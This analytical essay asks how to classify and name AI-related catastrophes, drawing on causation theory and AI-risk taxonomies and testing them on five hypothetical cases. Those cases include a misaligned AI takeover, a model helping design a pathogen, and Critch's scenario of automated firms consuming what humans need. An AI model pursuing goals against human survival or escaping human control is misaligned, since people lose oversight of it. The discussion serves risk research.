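The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The best-known modern version is the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory, which compares possible worlds. Roughly, we keep history the same until just before the supposed cause, remove the cause by the smallest possible change, and let events continue under the usual laws of nature. If the effect doesn't happen in the resulting world, it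 depended on the cause. Lewis also counts an event as a cause if a chain of such dependences connects it to the effect.

This works well for the pathogen case, where the change could be as small as a model refusing one request. Removing AI as a whole takes a much larger change, and the result depends on whether we imagine that neural networks never worked well, that AI arrived 30 years later, or that governments kept it out of laboratories. If the money and talent that went into AI had gone into physics instead, for example, the new weapon might have arrived sooner than the old pace of research would suggest.

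Courts have the same difficulty. Their usual test of factual causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a defendant who negligently destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor drowns without one. Without the defendant's act, the life preserver might have been intact, or heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway. Even if it had been there, someone would have had to throw it far enough and in time. The test gives a definite answer only if the people applying it imagine the same alternative.

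When a speeding train reaches a spot just as a tree falls there, a court can ask whether the speeding made a difference, rather than whether driving the train did. In the war case, one can similarly compare the actual boom with a boom that both countries share equally. If the equal boom would have been peaceful, the gap between the countries caused the war, and a world with plenty of AI could have avoided it.

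A simple but-for test also counts far too many things as causes. The Spanish Armada probably would not have been defeated without oxygen in the air over England or without Henry VIII's obesity, so both pass the test. By the same standard, AI is a cause in all five cases, at least of the catastrophe's timing, but so is the transistor. Lewis accepted such results. He thought that every event has many causes and that the purpose of a conversation determines which are worth mentioning. On his view, it may be true but not very informative to say that AI caused a nuclear war.

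Lewis also gave a version for events that depend on chance, which suits discussions of risk better. An effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the chance of the effect would have been much lower. Suppose the chance of nuclear war over a decade would have been 1% without the AI boom but is 10% with it, and the war happens. The boom then counts as a cause, even though the war might have happened anyway.

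### If the weapon was coming anyway

Suppose the boom in the new-weapon case starts in 2040 and produces a century of progress in ten years. States acquire the weapon in 2045, after 50 years' worth of progress, and fight a war with it in 2047. At the old pace they would have acquired it in 2090, so a skeptic could say that AI only changed the date.

But even if AI only made the weapon arrive earlier, it may have led to a war that would otherwise never have happened. With another 45 years, states might have negotiated a treaty, or the dispute that led to the war might have ended. AI merely hastened the catastrophe only if the war would still have happened with slower technological growth.

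Even then, people usually count hastening an event as causing it. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, contrasts this with how they treat delay. In his example, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and in June lightning starts a forest fire. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. Nobody would say the rain caused the fire, although it delayed it. Yet people readily say that lightning caused a fire without asking whether the forest would have burned some day anyway. Bennett suggests that causing a fire means making something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never".

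He adds in a note that the point is especially clear for deaths, since everyone dies eventually and whatever kills people only makes them die sooner. Humanity will also go extinct eventually, so if hastening an event didn't count as causing it, an asteroid that killed everyone next year would not have caused human extinction. The skeptic therefore can't deny that AI caused the war just because it would have happened later anyway.

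Bennett allows for exceptions. A massage might dislodge a blood clot that would have killed a patient within ten minutes, and also start another process that kills him two hours later. The massage delays his death but is still a cause of it.

His main aim was to show that the difference between hastening and delaying refutes the counterfactual account, at least as an account of what causes particular events. If you kick a pebble off a wall just before a wrecker's ball hits it, your kick causes the pebble's fall. On the counterfactual account, that fall would not have happened without the kick, so the fall that the ball would have caused a few seconds later is a different event. If a friend instead pushes you so that you miss, and the ball knocks the pebble off, the push delays the fall but does not cause it. On the counterfactual account, the same fall would therefore have happened without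 the push, only earlier. The account thus has to treat the two falls as different events in the first case and as the same event in the second.

The new-weapon case has the same problem. If a similar war would have broken out in 2092, whether AI caused "the war" seems to depend on whether that would have been the same war. Bennett's argument suggests that no consistent answer will match how people talk about causes. One solution he mentions is to compare whole states of affairs instead of particular events. We can then ask whether AI made it the case that a war with this weapon took place before 2050, which it did in the example.

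One reply from defenders of the counterfactual account is that delayers are causes, but calling them causes is misleading. Bennett considers a nurse whose therapy postpones a patient's stroke by a month. On this reply, it is literally true that her therapy caused the stroke, and we avoid saying so only because it suggests that she did something bad. Bennett answers that the sentence would not suggest this unless "caused" already meant more than affecting the timing. He also rejects as ad hoc a technical repair in which the earlier fall counts as a version of the later one but not the other way round.

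The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that hastening an event removes opportunities to intervene, while delaying it adds them, and that people care more about losing opportunities than about gaining them. This explanation fits the example of the new weapon well, because AI removes 45 years in which someone could have prevented the war.

Lewis later revised his theory in *Causation As Influence*, which he limits to deterministic laws. In the revised theory, one event causes another if changes to the first would affect whether, when or how the second happens, or if a chain of such influences connects them. Under this theory, AI caused the war of 2047 because it affected the timing. But a treaty that postponed a war for ten years would also be a cause of that war, just as the April rain would be a cause of the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common sense resists such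 results. For example, someone who takes poison after a meal may die more slowly, but we don't call the meal a cause of the death.

Schaffer and others have proposed that causal claims contain hidden comparisons, so that their full form is "A rather than B caused C rather than D". If Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and has an allergic reaction, stealing it rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. This approach seems the most useful for naming risks, because the skeptic and the skeptic's opponent can both be right. The AI boom, rather than ordinary growth, caused the war to happen in 2047 rather than 2092, but it did not cause there to be such a war rather than none.

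The law largely treats hastening a harm as causing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold that causes must accelerate their effects, so an act that delays a harm or doesn't affect its timing is not a cause. Courts are sometimes more lenient with a defendant who only brought forward a harm that was about to happen, as if he had contributed less to it, but a war that is 45 years away doesn't fit that description.

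The verdict can also depend on the period considered. Suppose there is a 20% chance that states will use the weapon within 20 years of acquiring it, whenever that is, and no chance afterwards. AI then adds 20 percentage points to the risk up to 2070, because the weapon would not exist by then without AI. It adds nothing to the risk up to 2120, because states would have faced the same 20% chance by then without AI. But if the extra 45 years of preparation would have reduced that chance to 5%, AI adds 15 points even over the longer period.

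### When another cause was ready

Sometimes AI causes a catastrophe that something else would otherwise have caused. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, who would have killed him otherwise, sees this and holds his fire. The first assassin is still a cause under Lewis's chains. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin taking aim.

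The chains fail if the second process gets further. Suppose an AI-assisted programme produces the new weapon and war follows, while a rival programme staffed only by people was a few months from producing the same weapon and starting the same war. We can write this as a small model in which each letter is 1 if something happens and 0 if it does not. Let A stand for the AI-assisted programme and H for the human one. Let a stand for war by the first route, h for war by the second, and W for war by either route:

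a = A

h = H and not a

W = a or h

In fact A and H are both 1, so a is 1, h is 0 and W is 1. If we set A to 0, h becomes 1 and the war still happens, so by a simple but-for test the AI-assisted programme was not a cause. Several philosophers use a different test, in which they set A to 0 but hold h at its actual value of 0, because the human programme never started a war. W then becomes 0, so by this test the AI-assisted programme was a cause. They test the human programme in the same way, by setting H to 0 and holding a at 1. W stays at 1, so the human programme was not a cause.

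AI can be a cause of a catastrophe that would have happened anyway. A government deciding whether to stop the AI-assisted programme should still care a great deal about the human one, since stopping only the first would not prevent the war. Pre-emption can also rule out AI as a cause. If a misaligned system was preparing to take over in 2050 and people destroyed themselves in an unrelated war in 2047, the system did not cause the extinction, however certain its success would have been.

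### Whether a free human choice breaks the chain

On all of these accounts, AI can be a cause of the new-weapon and war catastrophes. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who published a book on causation in the law in 1959, give a reason to deny this. *Causation Outside the Law* explains that they believed courts rely on an everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions", and that this distinction is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

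The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their theory in three steps. First, a cause must be necessary for its effect, or a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it. Second, of the conditions that meet this test, only free and informed human actions and abnormal coincidences of natural events count as causes. Third, if a later free action or abnormal event comes between one of these and the effect, the earlier one becomes a background condition rather than a cause.

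For example, a man plants a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates and lights the fuse, knowing that the explosion will kill a guard. The fuse goes out. A stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion, and the guard dies. Under the usual legal doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not cause the death, although he foresaw that kind of harm.

If we apply Hart and Honoré's theory directly to the five cases, very little of the harm counts as caused by AI. States choose to use the new weapon, leaders choose to start the nuclear war, and the group with the pathogen chooses to release it. Under the theory, AI did not cause the pandemic even though it designed the pathogen. The label "AI-caused risk" is therefore broader than the theory allows, because it includes harm that people do by using AI directly.

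Taken literally, Hart and Honoré's theory has the odd implication that the cause of an AI takeover would be the company that freely chose to build the system. Under the theory, only a human action or a coincidence of natural events can break the causal chain, and an AI system's decision is neither. But Hart and Honoré were not writing about machines that make choices, and an updated version of their theory might treat such a system as an agent.

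In Anglo-American law, though, a later human act breaks the chain of causation only if it is voluntary and, usually, if the person intended the harm or was at least reckless about it. The act doesn't break the chain if threats or necessity forced it, or if the motive came from the defendant. Leaders who attack a rival because its AI-driven boom is about to leave them defenceless may not meet these conditions, since their motive comes from the boom and they may believe they have no alternative. States that use the new weapon in an old border dispute meet them more easily. So the chain from AI to catastrophe may be harder to break in the war case, where AI contributes nothing to the weapon, than in the new-weapon case, where it helped make the weapon possible.

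Some courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the intervening act. MacAskill and Moorhouse described this route to war in 2025, so an AI developer in the 2040s could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. But a particular war is harder to foresee than a kind of war, and a court might require more than a general warning.

The main weakness of Hart and Honoré's theory for these cases is that it treats a human choice as either free enough to break the causal chain or not. Causation in law also fades gradually as more events come between an act and its result. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for almost everything that happens today, but he is not responsible for it. Thousands of decisions by researchers, companies, generals and voters come between an AI system that speeds up chemistry and a war ten years later. Even if none of them broke the chain,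 AI's contribution might be too remote to count as a cause.

### Describing the link before naming it

These views give conflicting verdicts on the same events, and a reader cannot tell which of them a writer has in mind from the words "caused by AI". A writer can avoid most of the confusion by stating three things before using any causal word:

1. The role: whether AI was an agent, an instrument, an accelerator of invention, a background condition, or some combination of these.
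2. The comparison world: what would have been different, such as no advanced AI at all, AI that arrived later, or the same AI with growth shared more evenly.
3. The time window: the period over which the writer compares the two worlds.

For the new weapon, the description might read: "AI sped up the research behind this weapon but did not design or fire it. At the old pace of research, states would have acquired the weapon around 2090 instead of 2045. Up to 2070, all the risk of war with this weapon comes from the faster pace." The writer can then say that AI sped up the weapon's development. To say that AI caused a war that would otherwise never have happened, the writer also has to argue that people would have used the extra 45 years to prevent it.

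For the war case, a description of AI's part might read: "AI made one country's economy grow much faster than its rival's, and the rival attacked with weapons it already had. If both economies had grown at the same rate, an attack in the 2040s would have been much less likely." Here "made more likely" is safer than "caused", because the writer doesn't have to decide whether AI still counts as a cause when the rival's leaders chose to attack. "Caused by AI" alone is clearest when an AI system chose or carried out the harmful act.

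## Checking whether an existing category fits

A writer who has described AI's part in a catastrophe may not need a new name for it, because people have sorted the dangers of AI into categories for years. A category that fits growth-driven risk would include the new weapon and the war but exclude the takeover and, ideally, the pathogen. Most existing categories were made for other purposes, such as helping engineers decide what to fix, so fitting poorly here doesn't make them bad categories.

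### Accidents, misuse and structure

The most familiar scheme divides AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain this scheme in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and argue that it misses a great deal. Misuse is using AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

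The takeover is an accident in this sense because the company never intended its system to have those goals, and the pathogen is a case of misuse. The other three cases fit neither category. In the new-weapon case, the systems that sped up physics and chemistry worked as intended, and the people who ran them wanted better materials and cheaper energy. Someone who fires the weapon may be misusing it, but that isn't misuse of AI.

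Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the scheme fails because it covers only the last step before the harm. They add a "structural perspective", which covers how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few of them wanted. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as designed, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

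Someone who explains a disaster as an accident or as misuse assumes that a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made it much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective instead starts from the assumption that in many situations the danger would be about the same even if one person behaved better. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

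Structure and AI can affect each other. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is an example of structure affecting AI. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

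The main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. AI could help a state track another state's missiles and submarines so closely that it might be able to destroy them all at once. The threatened state would then be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no autonomous systems.

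This example is very close to the war case. Here AI threatens the arsenal itself, while in the war case it makes one economy outgrow another. But in both, AI puts pressure on leaders and then takes no part in the fighting, so the existing definition of structural risk already covers the war.

The new weapon is harder to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a technology creates capabilities that could spread easily, or makes attack hard to distinguish from defence, and both questions apply to a decade of very fast invention. Their examples, though, are nuclear stability, cyber operations, monopolies, lost jobs and lost privacy, and none of them involves AI speeding up science. If states fire the new weapon because each fears the other will fire first, incentives explain the war. If one state uses it in an old border dispute, AI has mainly changed what that state can do. If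 the available weapons count as part of the "structure", it is hard to think of any effect of technology that would not be structural.

### Two later arguments about these terms

David Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that people should stop using "accident" and "misuse" as a pair. He expects reckless deployment of AI by default. He thinks calling the result an accident makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, while calling it misuse suggests that somebody set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. In his view, most people are just selfish enough to accept some existential risk for a large personal benefit.

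Some replies defended the old terms. Steven Byrnes wanted a short way to tell newcomers that he worries about AI killing everyone against its makers' wishes, because many of them assume he means the makers would do it on purpose. He also argued that the word "accident" doesn't clear anyone of blame, noting that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident blamed plenty of people. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point.

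This argument is about how much blame AI developers deserve, which matters a lot in the takeover case and very little in the new-weapon case. A commenter on another forum post proposed borrowing a finer scale from the law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. That scale could help describe precisely how badly the company in the takeover case behaved, but the developers who sped up chemistry in the new-weapon case may have done nothing wrong by any of its standards.

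That other post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone, treats "structural" primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a fixed list of risks. The takeover has structural causes if competition led the company to skip its safety tests, and so does the pathogen if a laboratory published a dangerous model to improve its reputation. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, and "structural risk" in this sense can't name a class that includes the war and excludes the takeover.

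The post does pick out two classes that the perspective brings to light. "AI risks with structural causes" includes the Uber crash and some stories in which competition makes people hand over control to AI little by little, which resembles the displacement case. The other class has the awkward title "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". It contains risks in which the immediate cause of the harm need not have anything to do with AI, and the post gives five examples:

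- Cheap AI-written misinformation makes it harder to respond to a global crisis.
- AI speeds up risky fields such as biotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing, and bad actors get hold of the results.
- AI helps states find and sabotage one another's nuclear launch sites, which makes nuclear war more likely.
- AI makes surveillance more rewarding, which erodes privacy.
- AI favours large companies, which leads to monopolies.

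The example about risky fields closely resembles the new-weapon case, and the example about launch sites closely resembles the war. The new weapon's users are states with ordinary motives rather than "bad actors", but this difference is small.

The class is still wider than growth-driven risk. It includes monopolies, although adding the word "catastrophic" would exclude them. It also includes harm that has nothing to do with growth. If a group uses a language model to flood a country with false medical advice during a pandemic, the group has used AI directly to do harm, yet the resulting deaths belong in this class because a virus caused them. The example about risky fields also covers both the pathogen and the new weapon.

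A commenter hoped that people would widely adopt the distinction between the two classes. The post's author replied that they had become less keen on this kind of sorting and thought it mostly added confusing abstraction. They now felt it was enough to remember that malice, incompetence and incentives can all cause harm, often together.

Other writers use "structural" more loosely. The forum post *What we're missing* predicts a period of upheaval that will bring unforeseen structural risks, whether or not people design advanced AI safely and use it responsibly. In this sense, the new weapon would count as a structural risk, as would most risks that are neither accidents nor misuse. A writer who chose the term would therefore have to explain each time whether it meant a perspective on risk, a class of risks, or whatever risks the other categories leave out.

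### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord instead separates existential risks from risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. The forum wiki entry *Existential risk factor* pairs the term with its opposite, security factor, which makes such a catastrophe less likely.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. According to the notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. Since he puts the total risk at about one in six, such a war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. That is more than most of the specific risks he examines, even though few such wars would themselves be existential catastrophes.

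The formula behind this compares the risk at the factor's present level with the risk at its lowest possible level. If X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of the factor, the factor contributes

Pr(X | f = f_now) − Pr(X | f = f_min).

In the example, f is the chance of a great-power war and f_min is zero. The risk falls by 1.7 points, from 16.7% to 15%.

The formula gives odd results when f is the speed of technological growth. Growth has not exploded yet, so f_now is about 3% a year, and the formula measures the danger of ordinary growth. The lowest level of f can also be more dangerous than higher ones, because in the models of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a world that permanently stops growing while some danger remains will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Suppose the long-run risk is 100% with no growth, 20% with growth at 3% and 30% with growth at 30%. The formula then gives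 20 − 100 = −80 percentage points, which makes present growth a very strong security factor. But moving from 3% to 30% growth adds 10 percentage points of risk, so explosive growth is a risk factor compared with today's growth.

Calling explosive growth a risk factor therefore requires replacing f_min with a chosen comparison, such as growth at today's rate. Any claim about what AI caused requires the same choice of comparison world.

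*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, another forum post, questions whether risks and risk factors differ in any meaningful way. If Y raises the probability of X, then X also raises the probability of Y, because both statements are equivalent to

Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X) × Pr(Y).

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 400 have explosive growth, 100 end in catastrophe and 60 have both. The chance of catastrophe is 10% overall but 15% in the futures with explosive growth. The chance of explosive growth is 40% overall but 60% in the futures that end in catastrophe. We can't tell from these numbers which is the factor and which is the risk. According to the post, the same thing can be both, and climate change is an example.

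The mathematics is right, but the conclusion follows only if we ignore causes. In the war case, preventing the boom would probably prevent the war, but preventing the war would not undo the earlier boom. Ord's question about great-power war is also about what would happen if the factor changed, even though he writes the answer with ordinary conditional probabilities.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "risk", which Kasirzadeh says can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the damage. The boom is itself a risk if the word means a cause, but if it means an event, the war is the risk and the boom is a factor.

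Even with these changes, "risk factor" doesn't distinguish the two growth-driven cases from the other three, because all five have risk factors. A race between AI companies is a risk factor for the takeover, and a publicly available biology model is one for the pathogen. Calling AI a risk factor implies that it contributes indirectly to the catastrophe, but doesn't explain how. The term is also defined in relation to existential catastrophe. If survivors rebuild after the nuclear war in the war case, the war is only a risk factor, and the AI-driven boom is a risk factor for a risk factor.

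Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are among those who have applied the idea to AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), they propose that already documented effects of AI could make other existential risks more likely, without human-level AI. Much of the paper is about power relations between states, between states and technology companies, and between states and their citizens. The rest of the analysis is about how AI affects the security and reliability of information.

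They suggest that the mere belief in a shift of power towards Asia could feed an AI arms race, which would make countries less willing to cooperate, less careful about safety and more likely to fight. It would also take money and attention away from other existential risks. In the war case, the shift of power is real and very fast, but the fear it causes has much the same effect.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't give faster invention a comparable role. They discuss new weapons as a result of war, since a great-power conflict might push governments to fund more dangerous ones. In the new-weapon case, a peacetime boom produces the weapon and the war comes later. They also limit themselves to AI that exists or is plausible soon, so a century of progress in a decade falls outside their scope.

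### Catastrophes without a single culprit

Several writers have described how AI could lead to catastrophe when no single system or person is responsible. This category might fit, since nobody planned the new weapon or the war from the start.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. An AI takeover is decisive in her sense. A new weapon that comes from AI-driven technological growth may destroy cities just as abruptly, but her formal definition covers only events that come from artificial superintelligence.

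Her full definition of accumulative risk requires a triggering event that makes an already weakened society collapse beyond recovery. The disruptions she considers include manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance, economic damage and malicious uses such as cyberattacks, but not faster invention. One could describe the war case in her terms, with a border incident as the trigger, but it involves one enormous disruption rather than the long series of small ones in her definition. Even the displacement case doesn't fully fit her definition, because it need not involve a trigger or a collapse.

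Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues describe the displacement case more exactly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to what people want, and laws and votes may not make up for that loss. When people lose influence in one area, they are more likely to lose it in others, as when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law. Small, steady improvements in AI are enough to cause this, even if no AI system seizes power.

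Displacement already has a name, "gradual disempowerment." That term does not cover the other two indirect cases, the new weapon and the war, because in both cases people are still in charge when they fight.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes a more general idea, that some processes tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one member of the group away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

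His main catastrophe scenario is the "production web", in which companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster, while people enjoy cheap goods and regulators lose track of what is happening. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

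In another of Critch's versions, engineering is automated before management, and in a third, the banks automate themselves and governments demand better reports. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. A focus on agents would mean trying to make each system care about human survival, while a focus on the process would mean trying to reduce the competition. Critch thinks both are worth doing, and arguably necessary.

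Parts of the growth-driven cases have this character. If one laboratory in the new-weapon case gives up its research, another will probably make the discovery, and in the war case, any government in power might fear being overtaken. The decision to fire is different, because a calmer leader might not make it. Critch also asks readers not to concentrate on how fast the technology develops, and he applies his concept to both slow and fast scenarios. It describes what makes a process hard to stop, so it covers a slow arms race without AI as well as an AI-driven boom.

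### Lists that include faster progress

Karnofsky comes closer in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. Besides misaligned AI, he lists imbalances of power, the early uses of AI, new forms of life such as digital people, policies and norms that might last, and the speed of development. Under speed, he suggests that society may not adapt well to rapid, radical scientific advances, in which case it would be good to find a way to limit the pace.

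To choose what goes on the list, he starts with a view he disagrees with, that AI will mainly speed everything up, so we get the same future sooner and need no special preparation. He uses this view as a filter by asking what AI changes apart from bringing forward things that would have happened anyway. If AI merely hastens the new weapon, it belongs on the list only if people would have used the extra years to prepare.

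The war case belongs under imbalances of power. Karnofsky suggests that AI might compress hundreds of years of progress into a few months, so a country a few months ahead would in effect be centuries ahead. He wonders whether evenly matched countries could agree in advance to share resources or territory, but he doesn't know how anyone would enforce such a deal. Under the same heading he mentions the opposite danger, that powerful AI spreads too widely, and cites Bostrom's worry about home biology kits as an example. His list separates the war from the new weapon and puts it next to something like the pathogen. This is reasonable for a list of things to work on, but it does not give us one category for both growth-driven cases.

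Two lists from 2026 have no category for risks from faster invention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides AI-mediated risk into three overlapping kinds. In AI-driven risk, the system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm. In AI-enabled risk, AI increases what a harmful user can do. Sociotechnical risk comes from interactions among people, institutions and technology. The takeover fits the first kind, the pathogen fits the second, and displacement fits the third.

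The new-weapon case does not fit AI-enabled risk, which Sienicki and Sienicki measure by comparing what a particular user can do with and without AI assistance. The states in this case may go to war without any AI assistance and still be able to do far more damage than before, because of inventions that AI helped to produce years earlier. The war could count as a sociotechnical risk, since that category includes incentives. But the category is very broad, and they acknowledge that every AI system people use operates in a sociotechnical setting. Their separate list of pathways to catastrophe includes military escalation, but they discuss it mainly as a danger of using AI inside military systems, where it can shorten the time for human judgement.

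The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, also uses three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, and help with biological weapons under malicious use. The topics under systemic risks are the labour market and human autonomy, so that class doesn't cover the war or the new weapon, though its name might suggest it does. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" in another sense.) The report mainly summarises evidence about general-purpose AI systems, and there is little evidence yet about wars they might indirectly provoke.

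Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does have a separate class for such risks in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Its five kinds of risk are AI systems acting on their own, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and "indirect effects". The last is a catch-all for what might go wrong because AI makes science, technology and the economy advance so quickly. As described, it would include both the new weapon and the war.

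His examples, however, are rapid advances in biology that change human lifespans or minds, unhealthy ways of living with AI, and the loss of a sense of purpose. Only the first depends on faster invention, and someone who learned what "indirect effects" means from these examples would not expect it to include a nuclear war.

### The nearest fit

The table applies the categories to the five cases. It leaves out "risk factor", which can apply to something in every case.

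| Category | Takeover | Pathogen | New weapon | War | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Structural risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| "Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accumulative risk | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Critch's agent-agnostic processes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
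| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Karnofsky's "speed of development" | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Amodei's "indirect effects" | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Two of the categories, Amodei's and the forum post's, cover both growth-driven cases. Amodei's is better defined, because it begins with the speed of progress, while the forum post's has better examples, because they include dangerous new technology and nuclear war. Neither is an established term, and both are broader than growth-driven risk. A writer could narrow either one by requiring that the harm be catastrophic, that it result from faster technological or economic growth, and that no AI system carry it out or serve as a tool for it, but most of the definition would then be new.

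"Structural risk" is good enough for the war case alone, and a reader who knows Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article will understand it at once. The new-weapon case most needs a name, because nearly all of these schemes classify risks by what AI systems do, what people do with them, or how they change people's incentives. Each of these criteria makes it easy to overlook an invention that outlasts the AI research behind it and that people later use for their own reasons.

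None of the categories focuses on the backlog of missing defences either. With such a backlog, no single invention causes the extra risk, and incentives may not have changed. Karnofsky comes closest when he remarks that society may not adapt well to rapid advances, but he gives this as a reason to slow down, not as a separate kind of catastrophe.

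## Choosing a name

No established category covers the new weapon and the war without also covering much else, so a writer has to choose a new name or broaden a familiar one. The obvious familiar name is "AI risk", and people who work on AI safety have already argued about how much it covers.

### What "AI risk" is short for

The argument took place in the comments on issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote the newsletter, had summarised four conversations with researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI, including himself. The title suggested that "AI risk" might be solved without extra work from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Shah estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without that work.

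Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that the title should have said "some forms of AI risk". He uses "AI risk" for any existential risk that AI causes, including cases where an AI system comes up with a wrong but convincing moral argument and people who believe it order their AI systems to do terrible things.

Shah replied that AI Impacts had looked for people skeptical of AI risk to interview, and all four it spoke to had argued against the same thing, a technical accident in which an AI system works against people. He thought this showed what "AI risk" now means to most listeners, whatever it meant originally. Dai suspected that the interviewers' questions had led the four to focus on accidents. The sample is also very small, and Shah was one of the four.

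Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, wanted to limit "AI risk" to technical accidents. He feared that a broader meaning would turn it into a buzzword and give journalists an excuse to write about the Terminator. Machine-learning researchers might then stop trusting anyone who used the phrase. He also thought outsiders would assume that all work on "AI risk" was equally worthwhile.

Dai replied that the Terminator films are about a technical accident, though an unrealistic one, so a narrow definition would not stop newspapers from mentioning them. Problems within the narrow class also differ in how much attention they deserve. He saw no point in separating technical from philosophical problems, because many are both. He compared defining "AI risk" as "technical accidental AI risk" to defining "apple" as "red apple".

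Dai's historical argument had the most effect. The earliest deliberate use of "AI risk" he could find was in the title of Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity*, which defined it as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". Dai thought it reasonable to extend this definition from extinction to existential risk in general. He proposed keeping the broad meaning and inventing a new shorthand for technical accidents, so that people working on them would not have to type out the long version.

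Barnett wrote that Dai had mostly convinced him, mainly because of the history, but he kept some reservations. In his experience, people form fewer hasty opinions about a problem when they hear it called "technical". He also noted that nobody wants "biorisk" to include the loss of biodiversity. Dai explained that "bio" in that word refers to bioweapons, which Barnett had not known. Barnett then wondered whether the real problem was terms that aren't self-explanatory.

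Dai thought he and Shah now had two clear terms, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk", and disagreed only about which one the short phrase stood for. Shah replied that about five people reading the comments had two clear terms, while everyone else used "a confusing mishmash". He preferred to follow common usage rather than define a term and try to get everyone else to adopt it.

Dai seems to be right about the history, and Shah is probably right about listeners. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses "AI existential risk" for a threat that AI systems pose to humanity. Critics often understand the term the same way. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for example, looks for checkpoints on the path to "extinction from rogue AI". A few examples can't establish what most people understand, but someone who hears "AI risk" for the first time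 is unlikely to think of dangers from AI-driven growth, such as a border war in 2047.

### Whether the consequences "flow through AI"

Dai wanted to count philosophical failures as AI risk "as long as the consequences of the failures flow through AI". He was not writing about weapons or wars between states, but by his test the new weapon might also count as AI risk in the broad meaning.

In the pathogen case, AI is clearly on the path from the failure to the deaths. The group's bad intentions lead it to send the model a request, the group uses the model's answer to make a pathogen, and the pathogen kills people.

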